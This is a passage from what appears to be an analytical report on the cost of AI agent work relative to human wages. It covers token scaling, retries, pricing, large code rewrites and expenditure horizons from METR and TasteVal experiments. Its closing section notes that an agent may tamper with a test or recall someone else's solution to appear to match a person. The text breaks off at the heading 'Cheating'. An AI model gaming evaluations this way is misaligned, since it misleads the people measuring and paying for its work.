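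Failure rates can also rise as tasks get longer. Zhao gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, chains of 24 or 48 arithmetic steps in which each step used the previous result. The long chains began with the same 24 steps as the short ones. In a pilot, 697 of 800 runs got those steps right in the short version, but only 573 of 800 in the long version. With a constant failure rate, the chance of completing all 48 steps would have been the square of the chance of completing the first 24. The actual chance was about 50 percentage points lower. In a later experiment, most of the extra errors on the early steps came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. These chains are very different from debugging a large program, but they show that a longer assignment can make even its early steps harder.

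### The cost of retrying

If the half-life model holds, an agent with an eight-hour half-life has a 0.5^5, or 3.1%, chance of completing a 40-hour job, because the job is five half-lives long. The agent would need 32 full attempts on average to succeed once. Each attempt contains five eight-hour blocks, so the total is 160 blocks.

Now suppose that a reliable check follows each block, and the agent saves its work whenever the block passes. Each block has an even chance of passing, so it takes two tries on average, and the five-block job takes an average of ten blocks of work. The check is far less useful if the agent can't save its work. If the agent had to start over after every failure, the job would take an average of 62 blocks, the same as the average number of coin flips needed to get five heads in a row.

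| Method | Eight-hour blocks | Tokens at 24 million per block |
|---|---|---|
| Check only at the end | 160 | 3.8 billion |
| Check each block, restart from the beginning | 62 | 1.5 billion |
| Check each block, retry only that block | 10 | 240 million |

For a job of n half-lives, checking only at the end takes n × 2^n blocks, while checking and saving each block takes 2n. An 80-hour job is 10 half-lives long, so the totals are 10,240 and 20. Checking each block helps less if success falls off more slowly. With a k of 0.6, the 40-hour job takes about 31 blocks with one check at the end, three times as many as with a check after each block.

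Failed attempts could also explain AISI's "billions for a week". Counting them, the agent in the first row uses about 3.3 million tokens per success on a one-hour task and 3.8 billion on a 40-hour task, an exponent of 1.9, even though the tokens for a single successful run grow in exact proportion to human time. But failed attempts can't explain the steep increase from a minute to an hour, because this agent rarely fails such short tasks.

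Zhao's experiment gives some evidence that checked restarts work. When the model received the correct result of step 24 and did only steps 25 to 48, its failure rate fell to about that of a short task. But someone had to supply the correct result. An agent that mistakenly approves its own work on Monday carries the error into Tuesday, so the five blocks are no longer separate.

Shorter blocks fail less often, but they add overhead from more checks and handovers, and each handover can lose information. The best block therefore isn't always the shortest. Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, modelled a 24-hour job for an agent with a five-hour half-life and found that blocks of three to six hours were usually cheapest. Some work, such as designing a system's overall structure, may not divide into blocks.

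### When cost grows faster than length

The tokens needed should grow roughly in proportion to human time when a longer job mostly contains more work of the same kind, and the agent can check each part and keep what it has finished. Recreating a toolkit with 40 commands comes close to meeting these conditions, because an agent can build and test many of the commands separately. Tokens can grow less than proportionally when a job starts with a large task that takes about the same number of tokens however long the job is, such as reading a codebase that the agent then uses for the rest of the project.

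The number of tokens needed grows much faster when errors stay hidden until the end, because each additional day makes an attempt both longer and less likely to succeed. A research project that depends on an early choice of method can have this problem even if the agent does every later step well. The parts of a project may also interact. Ten components have 45 possible pairwise interactions and twenty have 190, so doubling the number of components can roughly quadruple the places where a fault might arise.

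The harness can also make token use grow steeply. If every step adds 2,000 tokens to an agent's record and the model rereads the whole record each time, 10 steps use 110,000 tokens and 65 steps use 4.3 million, or 39 times as many tokens for 6.5 times as many steps. The record is then 130,000 tokens long, the length at which the harness used by McFadyen and colleagues replaced older material with a summary. After that, the number of tokens used per step stops rising, though the agent may lose a detail it needs later.

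For the 40-hour job, the illustrative figures range from 40 million to 3.8 billion tokens. The choice of exponent accounts for a factor of three, and failed attempts account for a factor of 32. Finding out how early an agent's mistakes can be caught would therefore improve estimates of the tokens needed for multi-day work more than measuring the exponent more precisely.

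## Converting tokens into money and comparing with wages

Claude Fable 5.2 is Anthropic's most capable generally available model for technical work. At its current prices, 120 million tokens cost $24 if the model only rereads text that Anthropic's servers have kept from earlier steps, and $4,800 if it writes every token. Real runs cost something in between, so we need to know the mix of tokens before we can compare a run's cost with a wage.

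### From tokens to a bill

Providers set separate prices for the text a model reads (input), the text it writes, including its reasoning (output), and text it has read before that the provider has stored in processed form (cached input). They multiply the number of tokens of each type by its price and add the results, as OpenAI explains to its customers. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices per million tokens of $8 for input, $40 for output and $0.20 for input read from the cache.

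The price of cached text matters for agents because they reread the record of their work at every step. Oz points out in *How to Cut Claude Token Costs* that the bill grows with the square of the session's length unless the harness shortens that record.

In this invented example, an agent takes 1,500 steps to do a job that takes a person 40 hours. At each step it rereads 77,000 tokens of earlier text, reads 2,000 new ones (its own last message and the result of its last command) and writes 1,000. The total is 120 million tokens, the top of the range that the illustrative power law gave for one successful run of this length. The table shows what the run would cost with Fable 5.2 and with GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens, $1 per million cached input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

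| Type of token | Number | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 115.5 million | $23.10 | $115.50 |
| New input | 3 million | $24.00 | $30.00 |
| Output | 1.5 million | $60.00 | $75.00 |
| Total | 120 million | $107.10 | $220.50 |

Cached text makes up 96% of the tokens but only about a fifth of the Fable bill. Without a cache, the same run on Fable would cost about $1,010.

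For the previous generation of models, Anthropic charged 25% more than the normal input price to store text in the cache for five minutes, and twice the input price to store it for an hour. If an agent waits longer than the storage time for a program to finish, it has to read its whole record again at full price. If this happened on 100 of the 1,500 steps, it would add at least $60 to the Fable bill.

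The agent also needs a computer to work on. OpenAI charges $0.48 for 20 minutes on a machine with 16 GB of memory, so a 20-hour run would cost about $29. Computing for machine learning research costs much more. In METR's 2026 optimisation experiment, experiment compute made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, so a run with $107 of tokens would cost between $360 and $1,070 in total. A person would have to run experiments too, so the comparison should include the cost of experiments for both the person and the agent.

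Finally, someone may have to check the result. Four hours of review at $100 an hour costs $400, nearly four times as much as the tokens. One attempt at the invented job then costs $536: $107 for tokens, $29 for the machine and $400 for the reviewer. A person at the same wage would charge $4,000 to do the job.

### Paying for failed attempts

An agent that succeeds a quarter of the time needs four attempts on average. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, therefore define:

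cost per success = cost per attempt / probability that an attempt succeeds

For an agent that never succeeds, the cost is infinite. Here is the 40-hour job at several success rates, with either an automatic test that costs nothing or a person who reviews every attempt:

| Success rate | Automatic test | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $170 | $670 |
| 50% | $272 | $1,072 |
| 30% | $453 | $1,787 |
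| 10% | $1,360 | $5,360 |
| 3% | $4,533 | $17,867 |

The agent costs less than paying the person $4,000 as long as it succeeds more than 3.4% of the time when an automatic test checks its work, or 13.4% when a human reviews it. A cheap, reliable test is worth much more to this buyer than a discount on tokens, since halving the token price would lower the 13.4% only to about 12%.

Erol and colleagues assume that qualified experts almost always succeed, so they take the human cost of a task to be the wages for one attempt. This understates the human cost of long tasks. Only 51% of the human attempts that Kwa and colleagues used from RE-Bench and HCAST succeeded. If half of all 40-hour attempts failed after the full 40 hours, the human cost per success would be $8,000, twice the wages for one attempt.

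The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which they aren't in METR's data. A more cautious buyer would let the agent try once and give the job to a person if it failed. At a 30% success rate with human review, this costs $536 + 0.7 × $4,000, or $3,336 on average. The buyer saves $664 per job, far less than the $2,213 that the table implies, but this figure doesn't assume that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first.

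The price per token can be a poor guide to which model to use. Erol and colleagues priced problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and let a human expert take any problem where that was cheaper. A correct answer cost $2.85 on average with OpenAI's o1 available and $14.01 with GPT-4o. The cost was higher with GPT-4o, despite its cheaper tokens, because it solved so few of the problems.

Human review makes this effect stronger. OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol would do the invented run for about $33 in tokens. Suppose it succeeded 25% of the time and Fable succeeded 50% of the time. With an automatic test, Sol would cost $245 per success and Fable $272. With human review, Sol would cost $1,845 per success and Fable $1,072, because the reviewer would check twice as many Sol attempts for each success.

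### Are longer horizons just a result of higher spending?

The cost of running AI agents has risen along with their time horizons. If companies are getting longer horizons mainly by spending more on each hour of equivalent human work, progress will become unaffordable, and forecasts that extend METR's trend will predict practical use too early.

Ord made this argument in December 2025, using a chart from METR's evaluation of GPT-5. The chart shows how each agent's time horizon grows as its budget per task rises. Ord divided the budget by the horizon to get an hourly rate, counting the hours a person would need to do the task. OpenAI's o3 cost $40 an hour at its most economical point, but $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. The human engineers on the chart cost $120 an hour at best.

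Agents with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly rates. Ord found moderate evidence that METR's trend depended partly on unsustainable spending, and that practical use would fall further and further behind it. He acknowledged several weaknesses, including that the chart covered few models and that METR had based its price estimates for the newer OpenAI models on o1, which was unusually expensive.

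Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a February 2026 reply from an AI safety research group, points out that the bill for running an agent can rise for two reasons. The agent may be doing larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, or it may be spending a larger fraction of the human cost on the same task. Suppose one agent does a one-hour task for $3 and its successor does an eight-hour task for $24. The bill is eight times larger, but both agents cost 3% of what a person paid $100 an hour would. Companies can repeat that kind of progress indefinitely. If the successor had spent $400 on the eight-hour task, it would have cost half as much as a person, and another such increase would make it more expensive than hiring someone.

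Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 came from agents completing larger tasks at a similar fraction of human cost, except for the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably relied on spending much more relative to people. The charts in its post use data it says are invented, so they illustrate the question but are not evidence for an answer. A commenter suggested testing the claim by checking whether inference costs double faster than horizons do.

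A 2026 estimate on the forum LessWrong comes close to that test. It is based on METR's public records of individual runs and includes, for each model, only successful runs on tasks close to its 50% horizon. For recent models, these runs typically cost about 3% of the human cost, and the fraction had not risen as horizons grew.

The large gap between this estimate and Ord's comes mostly from different ways of calculating the cost of an hour. Suppose an agent may spend up to $20 on any task. It solves two-hour tasks for $3 each and needs almost the full $20 only for eight-hour tasks. Its occasional successes on the eight-hour tasks raise the fitted curve and bring its 50% horizon up to two hours. Ord's method divides the $20 limit by two hours and gets $10 an hour, although the two-hour tasks cost $1.50 an hour. In METR's data, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median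 of $1.29, but reaching a horizon in that range required a limit of more than $10 per task. Across the models in the LessWrong analysis, Ord's method gave hourly costs between 9 and 64 times the median cost of a success.

Ord's rate is still meaningful as the budget someone must be willing to risk per task to get an agent's full horizon, but it isn't what a typical task costs.

The 3% has problems of its own:

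- It leaves out failures. At the 50% horizon there is one failure for every success, so the cost per success is 6% if failures cost the same as successes, and 18% if they cost five times as much. Including failures did raise the figures for o1 and o3 noticeably, though the analysis still found no upward trend.
- The token prices are rough. METR's data give only a total for each run, so the analysis uses the average of the input and output prices. For the invented Fable run, that would give $2,880 instead of $107. The method agreed reasonably well with the few runs whose exact cost METR had recorded, perhaps because METR's totals leave out much of the rereading.
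- The human cost is that of METR's contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on a few repository issues. For jobs like those, 3% of a contractor's cost would be 15–54% of a maintainer's at the same wage.

None of these problems would create a flat trend by itself, unless its size changed from model to model in just the right way. The analysis also recalculated horizons while counting a success only if it cost less than a set fraction of the human price. With limits from a quarter down to 1/32 of human cost, horizons still doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months. This is the strongest evidence against Ord's conclusion, since progress driven by lavish spending should have slowed under the tightest limit. (Fewer models met that limit, so its trend is less certain.)

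AISI's results at larger budgets suggest the same thing. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per task for its 14-hour horizon. At the invented Fable run's average price of $0.89 per million, those tokens would cost $45, which is only about $3 an hour even by Ord's method. AISI tested older models with different prices, but this estimate would have to be too low by a factor of 30 to reach a wage of $100 an hour.

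Costs are very different for open-ended optimisation. The best agents in METR's 2026 experiment had up to $10,000 to spend and produced gains worth 16 to 24 hours of human labour. If they used the whole budget, they cost roughly $420 to $625 per human hour, most of it probably for experiments. Ord's concern is justified for tasks like this, where an agent can always spend more for a slightly better result.

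### Falling prices and rising bills

An agent may be too expensive when it first becomes able to do a job. How long a buyer then has to wait depends on how fast the price of a fixed capability falls, and published estimates of that rate vary enormously.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Prices fell more slowly within market tiers, halving every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. But the models in each tier also got better, so these rates understate how quickly a given level of performance became cheaper. Using data up to early 2025, Epoch AI found that the price per token needed to match an earlier model's score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year.

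Newer models often use more tokens to reach the same score, so the price per token doesn't capture the full cost of reaching it. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) instead calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025.

| What the estimate follows | Change per year |
|---|---|
| Token price of mid-tier models (Du) | Falls 1.6-fold |
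| Token price of economy models (Du) | Falls 1.9-fold |
| Token price at a fixed score (Epoch AI) | Falls 9- to 900-fold |
| Cost of a benchmark run at a fixed score (Gundlach and colleagues) | Falls 5- to 10-fold |
| Cost of a benchmark run at the record score (Gundlach and colleagues) | Rises 3- to 18-fold |

The last two rows are compatible. If prices fall tenfold but the next improvement in the record takes 100 times as much computation, the cost of the record rises tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold fall in prices per year to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition between providers.

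For a buyer, the cost of a fixed score is the relevant one. If an agent costs R times as much as a person, and the cost of the same performance falls by a factor of f each year, the wait until they cost the same is:

years until parity = ln R / ln f

Ord's highest figure for o3 is $350 an hour, 2.9 times the cost of the human engineers. If o3's cost fell 5- to 10-fold a year, it would match the engineers' cost in about six to eight months. An agent that cost ten times as much as a person would take 12 to 17 months. So even if Ord were right about the hourly rates, agents would probably become affordable within months, rather than decades, of becoming capable of the work, unless the cost gap kept growing.

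Gundlach and colleagues have little data on agents. Their estimate for software repairs, a 4.7-fold fall per year, is based on 13 data points, and its 90% interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a slight rise. Falling token prices also don't reduce the $400 cost of the reviewer in the invented job. If tokens became free, the reviewer's share of the cost per attempt would rise from 75% to 93%.

### GitHub's $120,000 rewrite

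In September 2026, GitHub described a real project on a much larger scale: it had rewritten the software that runs its Copilot coding agent in a different programming language, Rust. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) explains how the engineer who led the work did it with agents. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that the project produced more than 800,000 lines of code in about 14.5 weeks, and that agents wrote most of it for roughly $120,000 in tokens.

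Downie (2026), in *Making the migration affordable*, quotes Toub's estimate that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. Toub doesn't give the team's size in that passage. If it had five engineers at $300,000 a year each, they would have cost $1.5 million to $3 million, and the AI bill would be 4–8% of that. This is close to the LessWrong estimate of 3%, although the migration is thousands of times as long as most of METR's tasks.

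But the $120,000 pays only for tokens. At the same salary, 14.5 weeks of Toub's time would cost about $84,000. Other engineers connected the work to the rest of GitHub's software and reviewed it, and Jovanović objects to publicity that credited one engineer and a team of agents. If these other engineers together spent as much time as Toub did, the total for tokens and labor would be about $290,000, or 10–19% of the human cost.

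Several other costs are harder to estimate. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that GitHub relied on automated testing as well as human review, merged the code in 128 separate changes and kept releasing new versions throughout. The machines that ran the tests cost money. The agents also had a working program to copy, which served as a complete specification and had taken GitHub's engineers years to produce. As Jovanović notes, no one has read all 800,000 lines, so any faults that surface later will add to the cost.

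The human cost is even less certain, because no one timed a team doing this job. A project described in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* offers a rough check. About ten engineers at the software company Sentry spent a year and a half converting 95,000 lines of code in 2021, at an estimated cost of $2 million to $4 million. At that price per line, GitHub's rewrite would have cost $17 million to $34 million, about 6 to 22 times the estimate based on Toub's remark. Lines of code are a bad measure of work, and the Sentry engineers may not have worked on the conversion full-time, but the gap shows how much a percentage of human cost can change when the human cost is estimated rather than measured.

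More detailed cost figures are available for the rewrite of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how agents using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translated about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. At least two other agents reviewed each agent's work, and an existing test suite with a million assertions checked the result. Sumner, who works for Anthropic, spent most of those days monitoring the agents, and estimates that a small team would have needed a year.

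The project used 72 billion cached input tokens, 5.9 billion uncached input tokens and 690 million output tokens, at an estimated cost of $165,000 (Willison, 2026). Cached input made up 92% of the tokens, close to the share in the invented run. At Fable 5.2's prices, the same tokens would cost about $89,000, and three-quarters of the saving would come from the lower price of cached input. The estimate also includes tokens used by the agents that reviewed the code, so it covers some checking that a person might have done.

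Both projects are successes that their companies chose to publicise. A fair average would include the tokens and salaries that other companies spent on rewrites they abandoned. Calling the difference between the human and AI costs a saving is also misleading, because GitHub would not have paid a team to do this. Toub writes that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. GitHub got software that ran 3 to 21 times faster in its own benchmarks, depending on the setup. Whether that was worth $120,000 or $290,000 doesn't depend on what a team would have charged.

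## Finding the budget at which humans overtake agents

When METR released RE-Bench in November 2024, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours per task. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, split over separate attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. The experts therefore overtook the agents somewhere between two and eight hours. METR also plotted the scores against spending, but left out the cost of experiments and didn't use the crossover point to rate the agents.

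An expenditure horizon is the budget, in dollars, at which humans overtake agents. Measuring it requires a task with a continuous score, an agent's score at rising levels of spending, and an estimate of what it costs for people to make the same progress. Progress on the task should also come fairly regularly. If people go months without progress and then have a breakthrough, no one can estimate the slope of either curve of score against spending.

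### Why a second run adds less than the first

The orchard model of Cunningham and Shetty, in which the robot reaches only the low branches, shows how much less a second run adds:

share of apples left = λ e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) e^(−r_H x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on the person and the robot, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples. The first term covers the low branches, where both can pick, and the second covers the high branches, where only the person can.

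Suppose the robot can reach 40% of the apples and finds those at ten times the person's rate per dollar (r_A is 1 per $1,000 and r_H is 0.1 per $1,000).

| Spending | Robot alone picks | Person alone picks | Human cost of the robot's harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 25.3% | 9.5% | $2,910 |
| $2,000 | 34.6% | 18.1% | $4,240 |
| $3,000 | 38.0% | 25.9% | $4,780 |
| $5,000 | 39.7% | 39.3% | $5,060 |
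| $10,000 | 40.0% | 63.2% | $5,110 |

The first $1,000 run does $2,910 worth of human work. The second adds only $1,330, and no number of runs can do more than $5,110 worth. The expenditure horizon is about $5,070, but a sensible buyer would switch to the person much earlier, when the next dollar picks as many apples from either of them:

switching point = (1 / r_A) × ln[ λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ) r_H) ]

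In this example, that is $1,000 × ln 6, or about $1,790.

The horizon also depends on who worked on the tree before. Earlier human work doesn't change it in this model, because a person thins out the low and high branches in the same proportion. But if another robot has already spent $1,000 on the tree, the horizon falls from $5,070 to about $1,800, and after $2,000 it is zero. An evaluator who tests a new agent on a program that older agents have already improved could easily conclude that the new one is useless.

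Real results vary in the way the model predicts, though they come from different programs. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for two days on a training program that he had tuned by hand. The agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, for a combined improvement of about 11%. METR's best agents found improvements of 1–1.5% in a program that dozens of people and some earlier agents had already worked on.

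The model assumes that people look for apples at random instead of heading for the high branches, and it leaves out the time and money spent waiting for experiments. It also gives no value of λ for any real problem. Cunningham and Shetty estimate, from a loose reading of the evidence in early 2026, that agents could replace about a week of human work on optimisation problems, but in another passage they say about a month. Narrowing that range requires measured curves.

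### What a 1% speedup costs a person

METR took its measurements in July 2026 on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model (124 million parameters) as fast as possible. Contestants must train the model to a fixed accuracy in predicting text, using eight H100 GPUs (AI chips). Between May 2024 and April 2026, they set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

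No one had logged the hours behind those records, so METR interviewed two contributors who had set 25 of them. They estimated their hours for six records:

| Record | Speedup | Reported hours | Hours per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.7% | 25 | 36 |
| 38 | 0.3% | 16 | 53 |
| 43 | 1.3% | 5 | 4 |
| 46 | 2.0% | 40 | 20 |
| 53 | 2.4% | 28 | 12 |
| 58 | 3.1% | 28 | 9 |
| All six | 9.8% | 142 | 14.5 |

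Contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed. On record 34, one contributor spent about 20 of the 25 hours looking for something to try.

METR then had Claude Opus 4.6 use the code changes, discussions and timing logs to estimate the effort behind every record. The model's estimates averaged 10 hours per 1%. For the six records in the table, the contributors' total was 1.58 times the model's, so METR multiplied all the model's estimates by 1.58, which gave about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is about $2,400 per 1%, which METR rounded to $2,500.

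The interviews and the corrected estimates agree closely, but partly because the correction comes from the same interviews. The model was also not good at judging individual records. It estimated about seven hours for record 46, while the contributor reported 40. The 95% interval for the correction factor is 1.07 to 2.62, which corresponds to about $1,600 to $3,900 per 1%.

The true cost could be higher still. METR didn't count the hours of people who tried but never set a record, or the outside research that inspired some of the improvements. One of the two contributors also reported spending about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, which METR's summary of the interviews calls "several days". Spread over that person's 18 records, this time would add 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours of direct work that the six records took on average. Leaving out computing costs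 matters much less, because the two contributors each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs for all their records, less than a tenth of the value of their labour.

Each 1% gain cost about the same as the record fell from three minutes to a minute and a half, so METR could draw the human curve as a straight line at $2,500 per 1%. It doubts that the line would stay straight over a wider range. The earliest records cost only about $200 per 1%, because contributors were mostly adopting existing techniques. Judging an agent that starts from one of those early versions against the $2,500 rate would greatly exaggerate its ability.

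### What $10,000 bought from the agents

METR gave six models one long run each, starting from record 78, which had a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each agent could use 32 GPUs at once and spend up to $10,000 over five days. In most runs, experiments accounted for most of the spending.

Training times vary from run to run, so when an agent tries hundreds of changes and keeps the fastest, part of the measured gain will be luck. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants. If each timing had a standard error of 0.2% and none of the 650 changes had any effect, the best one would still look about 0.6% faster. At METR's rate, that false gain would be worth $1,500 of human labour. METR therefore retested every apparent improvement at least 40 times. The gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, so both had an expenditure horizon of zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

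Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, with humans overtaking it at a budget of $3,300, which pays for 22 hours of work at $150 an hour. A person with that budget would be expected to make the program 1.32% faster, and Opus 4.8 had made the same gain by that point. By the end of its run it had reached about 1.5%, while a person with $10,000 would have reached 4%. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300, or 15 hours, and ended with a gain of about 1%. These figures count every gain that survived retesting, including those from changes that the contest's maintainer would reject.

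METR thinks its setup wasted money on experiments, but a more economical setup would hardly have lengthened the horizon. People need $3,750 to achieve the 1.5% gain that Opus 4.8 achieved, so a person with a larger budget would have overtaken it even if its improvements had cost nothing. The horizon could rise further only if the agent used the savings to find new improvements.

The human cost matters far more. METR recalculated the horizons for two other prices, and the hours here again assume a wage of $150:

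| Human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 (0.8 hours) | $160 (1.1 hours) |
| $2,500 | $3,300 (22 hours) | $2,300 (15 hours) |
| $10,000 | $14,400 (96 hours) | $9,400 (63 hours) |

Opus 4.8 matches between 48 minutes and more than two weeks of human work, depending on the human cost used. Its curve is nearly flat after the first few thousand dollars, so raising the human cost fourfold raises the horizon by about the same factor. If the 500 hours of background thinking were typical and belonged in the estimate, the human cost would be about $4,700 per 1% and the horizon roughly $6,400. Lowering the human cost has a much larger effect, because the crossing moves back to the start of the run, when Opus 4.8 had found a gain of only 0.12%. The order of the two models also changes. The $14,400 figure is above the $10,000 cap on a run, so it requires extrapolating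 the agent's curve beyond the data.

Despite this, the study supports the conclusion that autonomous agents of mid-2026 could improve a heavily optimised program, but then nearly stopped making progress. Even the best two agents each improved it only about as much as one or two human contributions to the contest did.

### Newer models

The July study had one run per model on one problem, so a lucky discovery could easily have changed the ranking. Record 78 already included some improvements by AI, which probably shortened the horizons. Training on the contest would have lengthened them, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed whether its models were trained on it.

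It is also out of date. Its newest models were GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, so it doesn't show where people would overtake GPT-6 Astra or any of Anthropic's Fable models. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on a constrained version of the contest called the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun. METR (2026) then judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results, mainly because it did well on the same test, but still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. The best current models would probably have horizons above $3,300 on the original contest, but nobody has published their curves.

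The best recent comparison with people is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which used eight other research problems to measure how well a model chooses experiments and interprets the results while a separate agent writes the code. Models and people had the same coding agent and up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 GPU. The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each problem, without AI help in planning experiments, and models were compared with the best human attempt.

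Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experiment compute as that standard (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would need about 17 GPU-hours to reach a result that took the expert 40. The efficiency ratio had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Opus 5.5 was also far cheaper, at an average of $282 per run against $9,123 for the experts, including computing in both cases. At the experts' rate of $119 an hour, $9,123 pays for at most 77 hours of work, or nearly two working weeks. An agent that reaches the expert's result for $282 can stop and keep it, so it stays ahead at every budget from $282 to $9,123. The expenditure horizon of Opus 5.5 on a typical TasteVal problem is therefore probably more than $9,000.

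This result is very different from July's, and better models are only part of the reason. TasteVal's problems start from a weak solution, so many easy improvements remain, while record 78 was the product of two years of competition. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' submissions by originality and found none with a component that was new to the literature, and the experts' submissions contained none either. But on NanoGPT, the contributor of record 58 introduced a new form of attention (the mechanism a language model uses to relate words to each other) in only about 28 hours. If a problem doesn't reward invention within the budget, people have few harder improvements to turn to when the agent's progress slows.

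TasteVal also provides a quick, reliable score after every experiment, which researchers often lack. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems and tested two older models. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts', and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With four problems, neither drop is statistically significant, and the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because the experts had worked with the score visible. But if Opus 5.5 also lost half its efficiency, its ratio would be about 1.15, and its lead over the experts would be doubtful.

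Another of their measures, the models' final scores relative to the experts', improved much more slowly, doubling only every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Recent models reach a good result much sooner, but the best result they reach within 40 GPU-hours has improved more gradually. The second trend matters more for an expenditure horizon. When the agent's curve is nearly flat, as in the free NanoGPT experiments, a faster start barely changes the budget at which humans overtake the agent.

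Agents can also use more tokens so that they need fewer experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, which raised its efficiency 1.38-fold and the total cost by 53%. The interval for the efficiency gain was 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped. It cost about $140 per run, by a rough calculation from their figures, and would save 11 of 40 GPU-hours, worth $28 at their price of $2.50 an hour. It would save money overall only if an hour of experiments cost more than about $13. METR's agents had 32 GPUs, which would cost $80 an hour at the same price, so extra thinking could have saved money there.

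### People working with agents

A company can split its budget between a person and an agent. If people use agents sensibly, the two together should do better than either alone, so the useful curve is the one for a person working with an agent.

Comparing that curve with people working unaided has become difficult. METR's first experiment, with data from early 2025, found that AI tools slowed experienced developers by 20%. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) consider the data from the follow-up experiment unreliable because more and more developers declined to take part, not wanting to work without AI. Those who remained probably had the least to gain from it, which would make the tools look less useful than they are. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up.

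METR's November 2026 pilot avoids the problem because everyone worked with an AI model, either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Fable 5 cut the time from eight hours to about 4.4, which METR calls a 1.8-fold speedup. At $150 an hour, the 3.6 hours saved are worth $540, so an employer should be willing to pay up to $540 more for Fable 5's tokens on such a job.

But the 1.8 ratio compares two models and can't be converted into a speedup over working without AI. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast on this task, Fable 5 might make them about 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slowed them down by a fifth, Fable 5 might make them only about 1.4 times as fast. The pilot also covered a single task, and the ratio could change with a longer budget. The better model's advantage might grow on a month-long project, but it would shrink if both groups ran out of easy improvements after a day.

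### What to report when the curves don't cross

An agent that is still ahead at the largest budget tested may be ahead at every budget, or the test may have stopped too early to show a person overtaking it. The slopes at the end of the curves help distinguish these cases. Suppose that after $20,000 an agent has made a program 11% faster and a person has made it 8% faster. The person is gaining another 0.4 percentage points per $1,000, while the agent is gaining 0.1. At these rates, the agent's 3-point lead shrinks by 0.3 points per $1,000, so the curves should cross after another $10,000, at about $30,000. If the agent were still gaining 0.4 points or more, there would be no crossing to project.

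In either case, the measured result is a lower bound, such as "more than $20,000", and the projected crossing is a forecast. The report should state the starting point and the date with the lower bound, because $20,000 of earlier agent work on the same program could shorten the horizon even if the agent hasn't changed.

When there is no crossing, METR suggests measuring the cost of each further 1% gain, because an average can hide how fast that cost rises. Opus 4.8 gained about 1.3% on NanoGPT with its first $3,300, an average of $2,500 per 1%. If it used its full budget, the remaining $6,700 bought at most about 0.2% more, which is over $30,000 per 1%. The average makes the agent look as good as a person, but the marginal cost shows that a buyer should have stopped it long before it spent the full budget. For an agent that never falls behind, the same calculation would show whether another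 $1,000 is worth spending, and it needs no human baseline.

Where a good human result exists, researchers can also compare the cost of reaching it. On TasteVal, the experts' runs cost 32 times as much as those of Opus 5.5. The true ratio is higher, because the human standard was the best attempt on each problem, and an employer can't know in advance which expert will do best. Experts made an average of three attempts per problem, so getting the best one cost about $27,000, or 97 times as much as an average run of Opus 5.5.

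## Checking that the result counts as a match

An agent can reach the same score as a person without doing the same work. It may have tampered with the test, benefited from a lucky measurement, remembered someone else's solution or produced something that nobody would use. All of these make the compute needed to match a person look smaller than it is.

### Cheating

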